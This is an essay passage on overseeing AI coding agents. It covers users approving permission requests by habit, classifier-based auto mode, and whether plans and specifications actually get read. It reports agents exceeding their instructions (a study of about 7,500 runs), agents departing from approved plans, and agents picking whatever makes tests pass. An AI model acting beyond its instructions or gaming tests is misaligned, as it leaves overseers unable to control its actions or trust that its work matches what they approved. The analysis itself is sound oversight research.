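People may also save attention by approving things they haven't read. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and over time many stop paying close attention to what they approve. A careful person would also approve most requests, because most commands are harmless, but saying yes becomes a habit. Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which classifiers (models that sort actions by risk) take over many of these decisions.

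It is not known whether people treat plans the same way. Plans are rarer than permission requests and more obviously important, which should make people read them more carefully. But they are also longer, and the person is usually waiting for the feature. A person can accept forty design decisions with one click, whereas a multiple-choice question at least makes them choose something. Toolmakers could check their logs for how often people send plans back and whether they take longer to approve long plans than short ones. If people approve both ten-page and half-page plans within 20 seconds, they aren't reading the long ones in full.

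### Departures from the agreed plan

Even when a person approves a plan carefully, the agent may not build what they approved. Every model in SWE-Clar failed to build some requirements that it could explain correctly. An agent may also find that the plan won't work. If the salon's card company refuses refunds on payments older than 90 days, the agent has to do something the owner never discussed, and it may pick whatever makes the tests pass.

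Agents also do things nobody asked for. Playtech describes *Overeager Coding Agents*, a study of about 7,500 runs with four coding products. In one set of tests, Claude Code never exceeded its instructions, but it exceeded them in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed one sentence about getting the user's consent. Rates ranged from 5.4% to 27.7% for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and from 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, which is built around asking permission to continue.

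Asking for permission therefore seems to keep agents closer to the request, though OpenHands may differ from the others in other ways. But more permission requests would bring back the clicking that auto mode was meant to reduce. Comparing the finished change with the specification takes less of the person's time. The agent could also list each departure from the specification and the reason for it, so that the person can read about the 90-day limit without reading the whole change. A reviewer would still have to look for departures the agent didn't list.

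### Whether a specification is worth reading

Farrag argues that specifications are the best answer to the unpredictability of AI models. The same request can produce different code each time, so a gap that an agent happened to fill correctly today may cause a fault when another agent rewrites the code next month. A written rule would still apply after the rewrite. Farrag also claims that discipline about specifications, not the ability of the models, is what limits the reliability of AI-assisted software. His evidence is a review of 67 sources and a small trial with three teams, which he calls illustrative. The claim is too strong, since agents in SWE-Clar still failed many tasks when they had the full requirements from the start. Eisele (2026), in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap*, argues more modestly that agents need enough specification for somebody to be able to check whether the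 code is correct.

The case against specifications is that an agent can write them as quickly as it writes code. A "decision complete" plan for the salon, with its interfaces, data flow, failure modes and monitoring, might run to 3,000 words. The owner would need 15 minutes to read it at 200 words a minute, and she would understand little of it. The rule about 24 hours would be one line among hundreds, so she would be less likely to think about colour appointments. The specification would go unread, as the code would have, and prose is harder to test than code.

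It makes more sense to divide the document by who can judge it. The owner should read the three rules and the two examples, because only she can tell whether they are right. An engineer or an AI reviewer can check the technical part against the code. Where possible, the agent should turn rules into tests, which nobody has to reread each time the program changes. A new button colour needs no specification, since the owner will see the result.

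Somebody also has to keep the rules up to date. If the owner later tells the agent to require 48 hours' notice for colour appointments and nobody changes rule 1, the next AI review will report the corrected code as faulty.
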